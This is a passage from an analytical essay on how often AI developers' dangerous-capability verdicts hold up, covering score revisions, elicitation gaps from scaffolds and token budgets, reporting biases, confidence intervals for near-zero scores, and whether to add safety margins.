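where *q*₁ is the chance that the test procedure produces a positive result if the model has the ability, and *q*₀ is the chance that it does so if the model lacks it. Suppose that false positives never happen, so *q*₀ is zero. If the procedure would reveal a real ability half the time, a negative result provides 1 bit of evidence and halves the odds that the model has the ability. If it would reveal the ability only 5% of the time, a negative result provides 0.07 bits and lowers the odds by just 5%.

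Estimating *q*₁ requires a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. METR's time horizon tests come close to having one, because newer models succeed on many of the tasks that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4's low estimates are therefore unlikely to be the result of tasks that no model could do. RAND's first trial had no such control. An agent later solved the same challenges in under an hour each, which showed that AI could complete them, but not that people using chatbots would have revealed the ability if o3 had it. The verdict on GPT-4 is therefore much better supported than the verdict on o3, although both count as upheld.

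### Score revisions were common

For at least nine of the thirteen entries, someone later published a different score for the same model on the same test. The nine are GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6. Some of the changes were tiny, and a few lowered the score.

None of the nine revisions came from rerunning the main test behind the verdict. Most were to METR's time horizons, and developers based their verdicts mainly on other evidence. The revisions therefore show that scores for these models are unstable in general, but not that nine verdicts were based on faulty evidence.

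Scores changed far more often than conclusions, partly because many models were well below their thresholds. By late 2025, some models were close to their thresholds or had scored too high for the tests to rule out that they had crossed them, so a score revision of the same size would be more likely to change the conclusion. The low overturn rate among older models may therefore be a poor guide to how often verdicts on recent ones will be overturned.

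### Gap sizes by cause

The next table gives a large and a small gap for each of six causes. Each row compares the same model or group of models before and after.

| Cause | Large gap | Small gap or none |
|---|---|---|
| More tries | GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 hacking tasks in one try and 43 in ten | Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.00 out of 1 in one try and 0.01 in twenty |
| Scaffold | GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.02 to 0.71 out of 1 on buffer overflows | Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about the same in Claude Code and ReAct |
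| Token budget | The best models' hacking time horizon went from about 2 hours to about 14 | Six models gained an average of 0.3 percentage points on HealthBench |
| New set of tasks | GPT-5's time horizon went from 138 minutes to 214 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's went from 56 minutes to 60 |
| Analysis of the same results | Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes | Most models' changed by 5–10% |
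| Developer or outsider | Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predecessor on part of RE-Bench, and METR 0.51 | OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation both got 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with one setup |

The analysis row shows that an estimate can change a great deal without anyone rerunning the model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated time horizons using only private tasks, which make up about 85% of the set. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

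The choice of curve matters too. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is how long the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. A single curve has to fit every task, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten it and push *h* upwards. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

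METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated task lengths might mean that the best models' horizons are about another 30% too high, although METR could not rule out any error from zero to 60%. Most of these changes make recent models look less capable, so they would not undermine a verdict that a model falls below a capability threshold. But the same curves raised 80% time horizons by up to 100%, which matters for a threshold that requires reliable performance.

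### Why the gaps have no average

The gaps in the table cannot be averaged because they are in different units. Percentage points and ratios can rank the same two gaps in opposite orders. A rise from 2% to 20% is 18 points and a tenfold increase, while a rise from 50% to 80% is 30 points but only a 1.6-fold increase. Percentage-point gains are also limited near the top of the scale, since a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. Ratios become meaningless near zero, and the ratio is undefined when a model goes from no successes to one.

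Measuring gaps in hours has a different problem, because an extra hour doubles a one-hour time horizon but barely changes a 14-hour one. Converting hours into success rates would require knowing how steeply each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, which differs between models. The steeper the fall, the more a doubling of the time horizon raises the success rate on tasks near the horizon.

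The causes also overlap, so adding the gaps together would count part of the improvement twice. Palisade's agent improved GPT-4o's results with a better scaffold and several tries, and some scaffolds let a model use many more tokens.

### Why any count would be biased

Surprising results are more likely to be published, which makes gaps look larger than they typically are. A researcher who spends a month on a new scaffold and gains nothing has less reason to write a paper. METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex gave no clear advantage is a useful exception. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) acknowledged that his examples of bad elicitation were "cherry-picked" because public information did not allow a systematic analysis.

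Most of the other biases lead to undercounting overturned verdicts. Researchers seldom retest old models, and the ones they do retest are not typical. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) left out 19 of the 33 models that METR had measured before, for reasons that included that the developer had withdrawn the model, that it didn't work with the new scaffold, and that it was far from the frontier when released. If a better scaffold appears two years after a model's release, there may be nobody able or willing to try it on that model.

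Outsiders usually cannot rerun the tests behind a verdict because developers keep the tasks private. Developers have good reason to do so, since a published weapons test could help an attacker and a published hacking task could end up in training data. But Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, point out that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. They write that companies that report too little uplift to matter in red-teaming almost never publish the protocol and the reasoning behind the threshold. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) similarly found that all the reports it examined were weak on examples of test material and details of elicitation.

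Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, let authors show sensitive material to a confidential panel instead of publishing it. If even that is impossible, authors could still describe their results but could not use them to claim that a model is below a threshold. The proposal would make more verdicts testable, but only those in papers submitted to the conference, and companies publish most verdicts in their own system cards.

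Verdicts are also harder to overturn when their wording is vague or their thresholds are undefined. Counting overturned verdicts is therefore a bad way to compare companies, because it makes the vaguer ones look better. OpenAI's verdict on GPT-5.2 is the closest to being overturned, partly because it was unusually firm.

Precautionary classification has a similar effect, because it replaces a negative verdict that later evidence could have contradicted. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) observed that companies had denied having models with dangerous capabilities until about three months earlier. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities in biology. The negative verdicts most likely to fail thus disappeared before anyone could test them. A cautious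 policy should do this, but it leaves mostly easier cases in the count.

The net effect of these biases cannot be calculated. Publication bias exaggerates the typical size of gaps, while private tasks, vague wording, precautionary labels and the lack of retests all make overturned verdicts harder to find. The true overturn rate is therefore more likely to be above the observed rate than below it, and an observed rate of zero cannot be an overestimate.

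### Counts by other researchers

No one seems to have systematically counted how often threshold verdicts were overturned. When Stein-Perlman announced his website on companies' tests in 2025, he called it "approximately the only analysis of companies' model evals" that he knew of. He examined whether the companies' evidence supported their conclusions, but did not count how often later evidence contradicted them.

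The closest large study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers general benchmarks. It combined about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Results reported only by the developer were more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Independent checks would be especially useful for tests of agents, because many verdicts that rule out a capability in hacking or AI research depend on them.

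Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). They also give a figure of 7.2% for all combinations that more than one party had reported, but this probably includes many combinations for which the parties had not reported the same measure, so no disagreement could show up.

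The 51.9% is evidence that score revisions are common, but it is not an error rate. Chance can easily produce a 5% difference on a small benchmark, and the 5% cutoff is not adjusted for this. Organisations may also have chosen to retest models whose scores looked suspicious. Readers usually cannot work out why two scores differ, because 95.6% of the results did not include the maximum number of tokens. A 6% difference on a general benchmark would also rarely change a verdict about dangerous capabilities.

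### Outdated claims in academic papers

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) measures how far the models tested in academic papers were behind the best models available at the time. This gap can also make claims about AI misleading. Gringras and Salahshoor found 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026, of which 18,574 tested a named language model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and education. An AI model extracted the details from the abstracts, and two people checked a sample of its work.

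They measured the distance on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model then available. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Among papers from 2025 and 2026, 983 had tested nothing newer than the GPT-3.5 generation.

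The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, which most papers do not mention. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests were run 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year. The 746 papers with usable dates had a median gap of 3.52, so 180 days may be too short, although researchers who report their dates may also be more careful about choosing models.

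Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. Of the papers with accessible full text that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% mentioned whether it was on. In fields where a human comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers failed on three counts. They tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, had poor or poorly described elicitation, and made a general claim about AI without a human comparison. A looser definition of the third failure raised the figure to 36.8%.

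Neither 8.9% nor any other figure from the audit is an error rate for system cards. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, and they state that they cannot tell whether any paper's conclusion would change with a better model. They expected papers with negative conclusions to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference.

The main problem measured in the audit, the distance between the tested models and the frontier, also hardly applies to a new system card. A developer tests the model it is about to release, which is often among the best available, and names it in the verdict. It also has much better access than most academics, including to versions trained not to refuse. Its verdict can still be wrong because of weak elicitation, a small token budget or an easy test, but distance from the frontier doesn't measure any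 of these. The audit is more relevant to people who cite system cards later. OpenAI's 2024 rating of GPT-4o may still be correct for GPT-4o, but anyone who cites it as evidence of what AI can do in late 2026 is relying on a model more than two years old.

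## What the record implies for error bars

At least nine of the thirteen models in the tally later received a different score on the same test, so a reader of a new system card needs to know how far its scores might move. An error bar, the range an evaluator reports around a score, should show this, but the usual kind reflects only chance. It leaves out the effects of the scaffold and the token budget, which caused the largest gaps, and any difference between test and real-world performance.

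Many published results have no error bars. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and adds that most published error bars have no clear label. Anthropic, for example, described some of its bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without saying whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide as a bar of one standard error on each side, so a reader who mistakes standard error bars for 95% confidence intervals will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

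### What a confidence interval covers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. The evaluator wants to know the model's average score on the whole set but sees its answers to only *n* questions. If each answer is right or wrong and the average score is *s*, the standard error is

SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

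and the 95% confidence interval is *s* ± 1.96 × SE. AISI's set of capture-the-flag tasks, for example, contains 71 tasks. If a model tried each task once and solved half of them, the standard error would be 5.9 percentage points and the interval would run from 38% to 62%.

This interval combines two kinds of chance. The evaluator might have picked easier or harder questions, and the model might have answered the same questions differently on another try. Miller separates them. If the model tries each question *K* times, the square of the standard error is

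SE² = (*V*(questions) + *V*(answers) / *K*) / *n*

where *V*(questions) is how much the model's success rate varies between questions, and *V*(answers) is how much its answers to a single question vary on average. Extra tries reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, difficulty is evenly spread, so *V*(questions) is 1/12 and *V*(answers) is 1/6. On 71 such tasks, going from one try to five would narrow the interval from ±11.6 points to ±7.9, but even unlimited tries would leave it at ±6.7. An evaluator who counted the 355 attempts as 355 separate tasks would report ±5.2, which is too narrow.

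Intervals are also too narrow if an evaluator ignores the fact that some tasks are related. A model that understands a passage of text will probably answer several questions about it correctly, so those questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ(*sᵢ* − *s*)(*sⱼ* − *s*))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions *i* and *j* from the same group. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction added 10%.

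Hacking tests can have the same problem when several tasks depend on the same trick. METR accounts for this in its time horizon estimates by sorting its 228 tasks into about 80 families. It calculates an interval by resampling the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task.

### When a model solves nothing

Evaluators often rule out a capability based on scores at or near zero, where the standard formula fails. If a model solves nothing, *s* is zero, so the standard error is also zero, with or without the correction for related tasks. The interval shrinks to a point, as if the evaluator had proved that the model could never succeed.

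Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise the formula because it depends on the central limit theorem (CLT). The theorem describes how averages behave in large samples, but many specialised tests have fewer than a hundred questions. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

An exact calculation avoids the problem. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

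*p*(upper) = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model solves none of 20 tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is 13.9%. A model with a higher rate would have a more than 95% chance of solving at least one of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 failures and no successes. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 failures and no successes.

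Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. One is a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, which gives an upper bound of 13.3% for zero successes in 20 attempts. The difference from the exact bound is too small to affect most verdicts, and when a lab is ruling out a capability, an interval that is slightly too wide is safer than one that is too narrow.

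Whether the tasks are independent matters far more than the choice of formula. If the 20 tasks form five groups of four, and a model can solve either every task in a group or none, the evaluator has only five independent results and the upper bound rises to 45%.

Repeated attempts at one task support a narrower conclusion than attempts at many tasks. When OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed one cyber range scenario 16 times in a row, the upper bound on its success rate in that scenario was 17%. It later succeeded in one of 30 trials, which is well within that bound. But the 16 failures were little evidence of how the agent would do against other networks.

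### Adding the token budget

The 13.9% bound applies only under the conditions of the test. If the evaluator allowed 2 million tokens per task, the bound holds only up to that limit, and an attacker may use more.

AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.64 doublings, so the model gains about 5.4 points per doubling. If the model that solved none of the 20 tasks gained at the same rate, the upper bound with *t* tokens would be

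*p*(upper) ≈ 13.9% + 5.4 points × log₂(*t* / 2 million)

| Tokens per task | Doublings from 2 million | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0 | 13.9% |
| 10 million | 2.3 | 26% |
| 50 million | 4.6 | 39% |
| 100 million | 5.6 | 44% |

Only the first row is a true 95% bound. The others are scenarios, because the 5.4-point rate comes from an illustration, not from measurements of this model.

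The calculation also assumes that extra tokens add the same number of points whatever the model's starting score. It would be equally reasonable to assume that they multiply the odds of success. The odds for AISI's hypothetical model rise by a factor of 8.1, and applying that factor would raise the upper bound at 50 million tokens to 57% instead of 39%. But if the model's true success rate at 2 million tokens were 1%, multiplying the odds would raise it to only 8%, while adding points would raise it to 26%. Multiplying the odds would leave a model with no ability at zero. The two assumptions give very different answers for the weak models that developers most often rule out.

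Some evidence suggests that each doubling of the token budget brings a steady gain. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two cyber ranges rose with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill.

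Other tasks show a different pattern. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents that train other AI models. Doubling an agent's token use, from half its budget to all of it, added 2.1 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 9.8 on HumanEval, a programming test. On harder problems, scores soon stopped improving because the agents spent the extra tokens refining their initial strategy instead of finding a better one.

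Whether more spending raises scores also depends on the kind of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on the hacking benchmark Cybench rose unevenly with spending, but that more spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on BOTS v1 with about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models used.

The 39% figure is therefore a good reason to run a longer test rather than rely on the figure itself. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so repeating all 20 tasks once at that limit would cost about $200. If the model still solved none of them, the upper bound at 50 million tokens would be 13.9% and would not depend on an assumption about how fast scores rise.

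### More tasks cannot correct a biased test

A confidence interval measures noise, the variation that would average out if an evaluator repeated the test with new tasks and attempts. Bias is an error that stays the same however often the evaluator repeats the test. The expected squared error of a score combines them:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

As *n* grows, only the second term shrinks.

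Meta's buffer-overflow tests in CyberSecEval 2 had a large bias and little noise. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 with Meta's prompt and 0.71 on a single try with Naptime. Suppose the 0.05 came from half-solving 10% of the tasks and failing the rest. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.08. Meta generated its test programs automatically, so it could have created 10,000 and narrowed the interval to 0.047–0.053. Both intervals would have been accurate for a model answering immediately without tools, but the larger test would have made Meta more confident in a score that badly understated what the model could do.

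Asking each question again would not have helped much either. Bhatt and colleagues had already queried the models several times and averaged the scores, which reduces noise in the answers but does not remove the bias.

Naptime's own results were also too low in places, which shows that a retest can remove one bias and still leave another. On the original version of Meta's advanced memory tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 over 20 tries with up to 16 steps each. When Glazunov and Brand raised the limit to 32 steps, it scored 0.76.

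AISI's hacking tasks provide a recent example of bias. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time, so the limit had caused its earlier failures on that task. AISI calculates its error bars by resampling tasks and runs, all under the same limit, so they could not have included this error.

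Adding tasks does narrow the error bars when the problem is noise. After METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### METR's estimate of its own uncertainty

METR has examined the uncertainty in its time horizons more openly than most evaluators have. In a January note, METR (2026) explains that its error bars have usually covered about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and the note's author had "no idea" whether the true value was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models.

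In another note in March 2026, METR compared the sources of this uncertainty and concluded that the most important was the choice of tasks, which alone often shifts an estimate by a factor of two either way. About 230 tasks have to cover work that takes humans anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, so the result depends heavily on which kinds of task are common at each length. If most of the ten-hour tasks involve optimising code, for example, a model that is unusually good at optimisation will get a long time horizon.

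The choice of curve mattered less, since the alternative curves mostly gave results inside the published interval. That is reassuring, but the results fell inside partly because the interval was so wide, and a wide interval can include a modelling error without measuring it.

METR's intervals also leave out uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. According to METR, about 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. If so, a model that solves those tasks will get a time horizon that is too long.

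To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths and measured how much the time horizons changed. It then extended that trend backwards to guess the time horizons with no noise. For Opus 4.6, the estimate fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. This correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the time horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced the time horizons of recent models by only 10–15%.

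Error bars of a factor of two often still allow a clear verdict. If a model's estimated time horizon is one hour and the warning level is 20 hours, doubling the estimate doesn't change the verdict. If the estimate is 12 hours, the same factor gives a range of 6 to 24 hours, and the developer could not rule out that the model had reached the warning level. Near the limit of the task set, a factor of two is too narrow. METR's first interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 98 hours, almost seven times the estimate.

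### When benchmarks make models look too capable

The usual interval also omits errors that make a model look too capable. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. It also found that 80% time horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% ones, so a model that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks might succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about two hours. In METR's first trial with experienced programmers, AI tools made them slower.

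Tests of hacking can overstate a model's ability for similar reasons. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which may lower scores considerably, but current results do not show by how much.

These errors do not necessarily cancel out the effects of weak elicitation, because the two affect different claims. Weak elicitation makes a developer underestimate what the model can do, while an unrealistically tidy test makes it overestimate what people will achieve with the model in practice. Suppose a better scaffold would raise a model's success rate by 20 points and active defenders would lower it by 20. The reported score would be right for a skilled attacker against a defended network, but 20 points too low for the same attacker against one without active defenders.

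A developer should therefore estimate the two errors separately. If it believes that real conditions will make an attack much harder, it needs evidence, such as a test with defenders. Otherwise, it could dismiss almost any high score by saying that benchmarks generally overstate capabilities.

### Whether to add a safety margin

One way to allow for weak elicitation is to add a margin above the statistical upper bound. The developer would rule out a capability only if

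*U* + *m* < *T*

where *U* is the upper bound from the test, *m* is the margin for elicitation and budget, and *T* is the warning level. For the model that failed all 20 tasks, *U* is 13.9%. If *m* is 25 points, the total is 38.9%, so the developer could rule out the capability if the warning level were 50% but not if it were 30%.

A margin on the upper side makes sense because a rule-out is a claim about the most a model can do. Evaluators can easily miss an ability the model has and are less likely to credit it with one it lacks, although memorised answers and faulty graders can lead them to do so.

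The two possible mistakes also have different costs. If *C* is the cost of applying safeguards to a harmless model and *H* is the cost of releasing a dangerous one without them, safeguards are worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

*C* / (*C* + *H*)

If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 19 times as harmful as adding safeguards to a safe one, the developer should apply safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but for biological weapons the ratio could be far higher than 19.

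The argument against adding the same margin to every result is that elicitation gaps vary too much. Naptime greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score but barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Larger budgets greatly improved models' hacking results, but on the medical benchmark HealthBench, all the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget. A 25-point margin might be too small for a strong model in a poor scaffold, while for a weak model that had already stopped improving, the whole margin would be an overestimate.

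A large fixed margin could also make the test pointless. With 25 points added to every result, no developer could rule out a capability with a warning level of 20%, even if its model failed a thousand tasks in a row. Every verdict would be "cannot rule out", so readers could not tell which models had come close. Companies would also apply safeguards to models that did not need them and refuse more requests from legitimate researchers.

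The tally gives some support to both sides. None of the seven settled verdicts was overturned, but newer models are much closer to their thresholds.

It is better to measure the margin where possible. A developer can run some of its tasks with a much larger budget and a second scaffold, then use the gain as the margin for the rest. If it has not done this and the score is close to the warning level, an assumed margin is better than none. In either case, it should report the margin separately from the confidence interval so readers can see which part comes from data and which from judgement.

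### Better reporting and what it costs

The easiest improvement is to state the conditions of the test. A system card could give the token limit, the number of attempts, the scaffold and the meaning of each error bar in a few lines. This would help readers notice a weak test, but it would not improve the test itself.

A capability curve, which shows the score at each budget, is much more informative. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, readers know that it is a lower bound. A flat curve is more reassuring, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that it may reflect a limit on turns or time instead of the model's ability. They also point out that the high end of the curve indicates what well-funded attackers could do, and the low end what almost anyone could.

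Curves get much more expensive to measure as tasks get longer. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour of work, and billions for a week. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens, 20 times the limit in AISI's hacking tests. The most expensive attempts in those tests cost just under $60, so a billion-token attempt could cost about $1,200 at the same rate. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but it still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

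Testing several scaffolds addresses a different source of bias and mainly takes engineering time. It also creates a small statistical problem, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 6 points, the highest score would overstate the model's ability by about 5 points on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the final score on another, although that requires more tasks. For a rule-out, they could also accept the error, since it makes the verdict more cautious.

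Developers cannot save much of this work by reusing results from an earlier model. Because newer models gain more from large budgets, a margin measured on last year's model will probably be too small. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

Even a thorough test cannot include techniques that nobody has invented, so developers also need to retest models after release. They could do this on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, and whenever a much better scaffold appears or token prices fall sharply. They would have to keep the original weights, tasks and settings, and assign staff to repeat old tests while newer models also needed evaluation.

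If developers retested every model on a schedule and published all the results, including the uneventful ones, they could also base safety margins on the gaps observed between pre-release and later results. By the same formula as for the 20 failed tasks, they would need 59 independent verdicts, all upheld, to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such verdicts are wrong.
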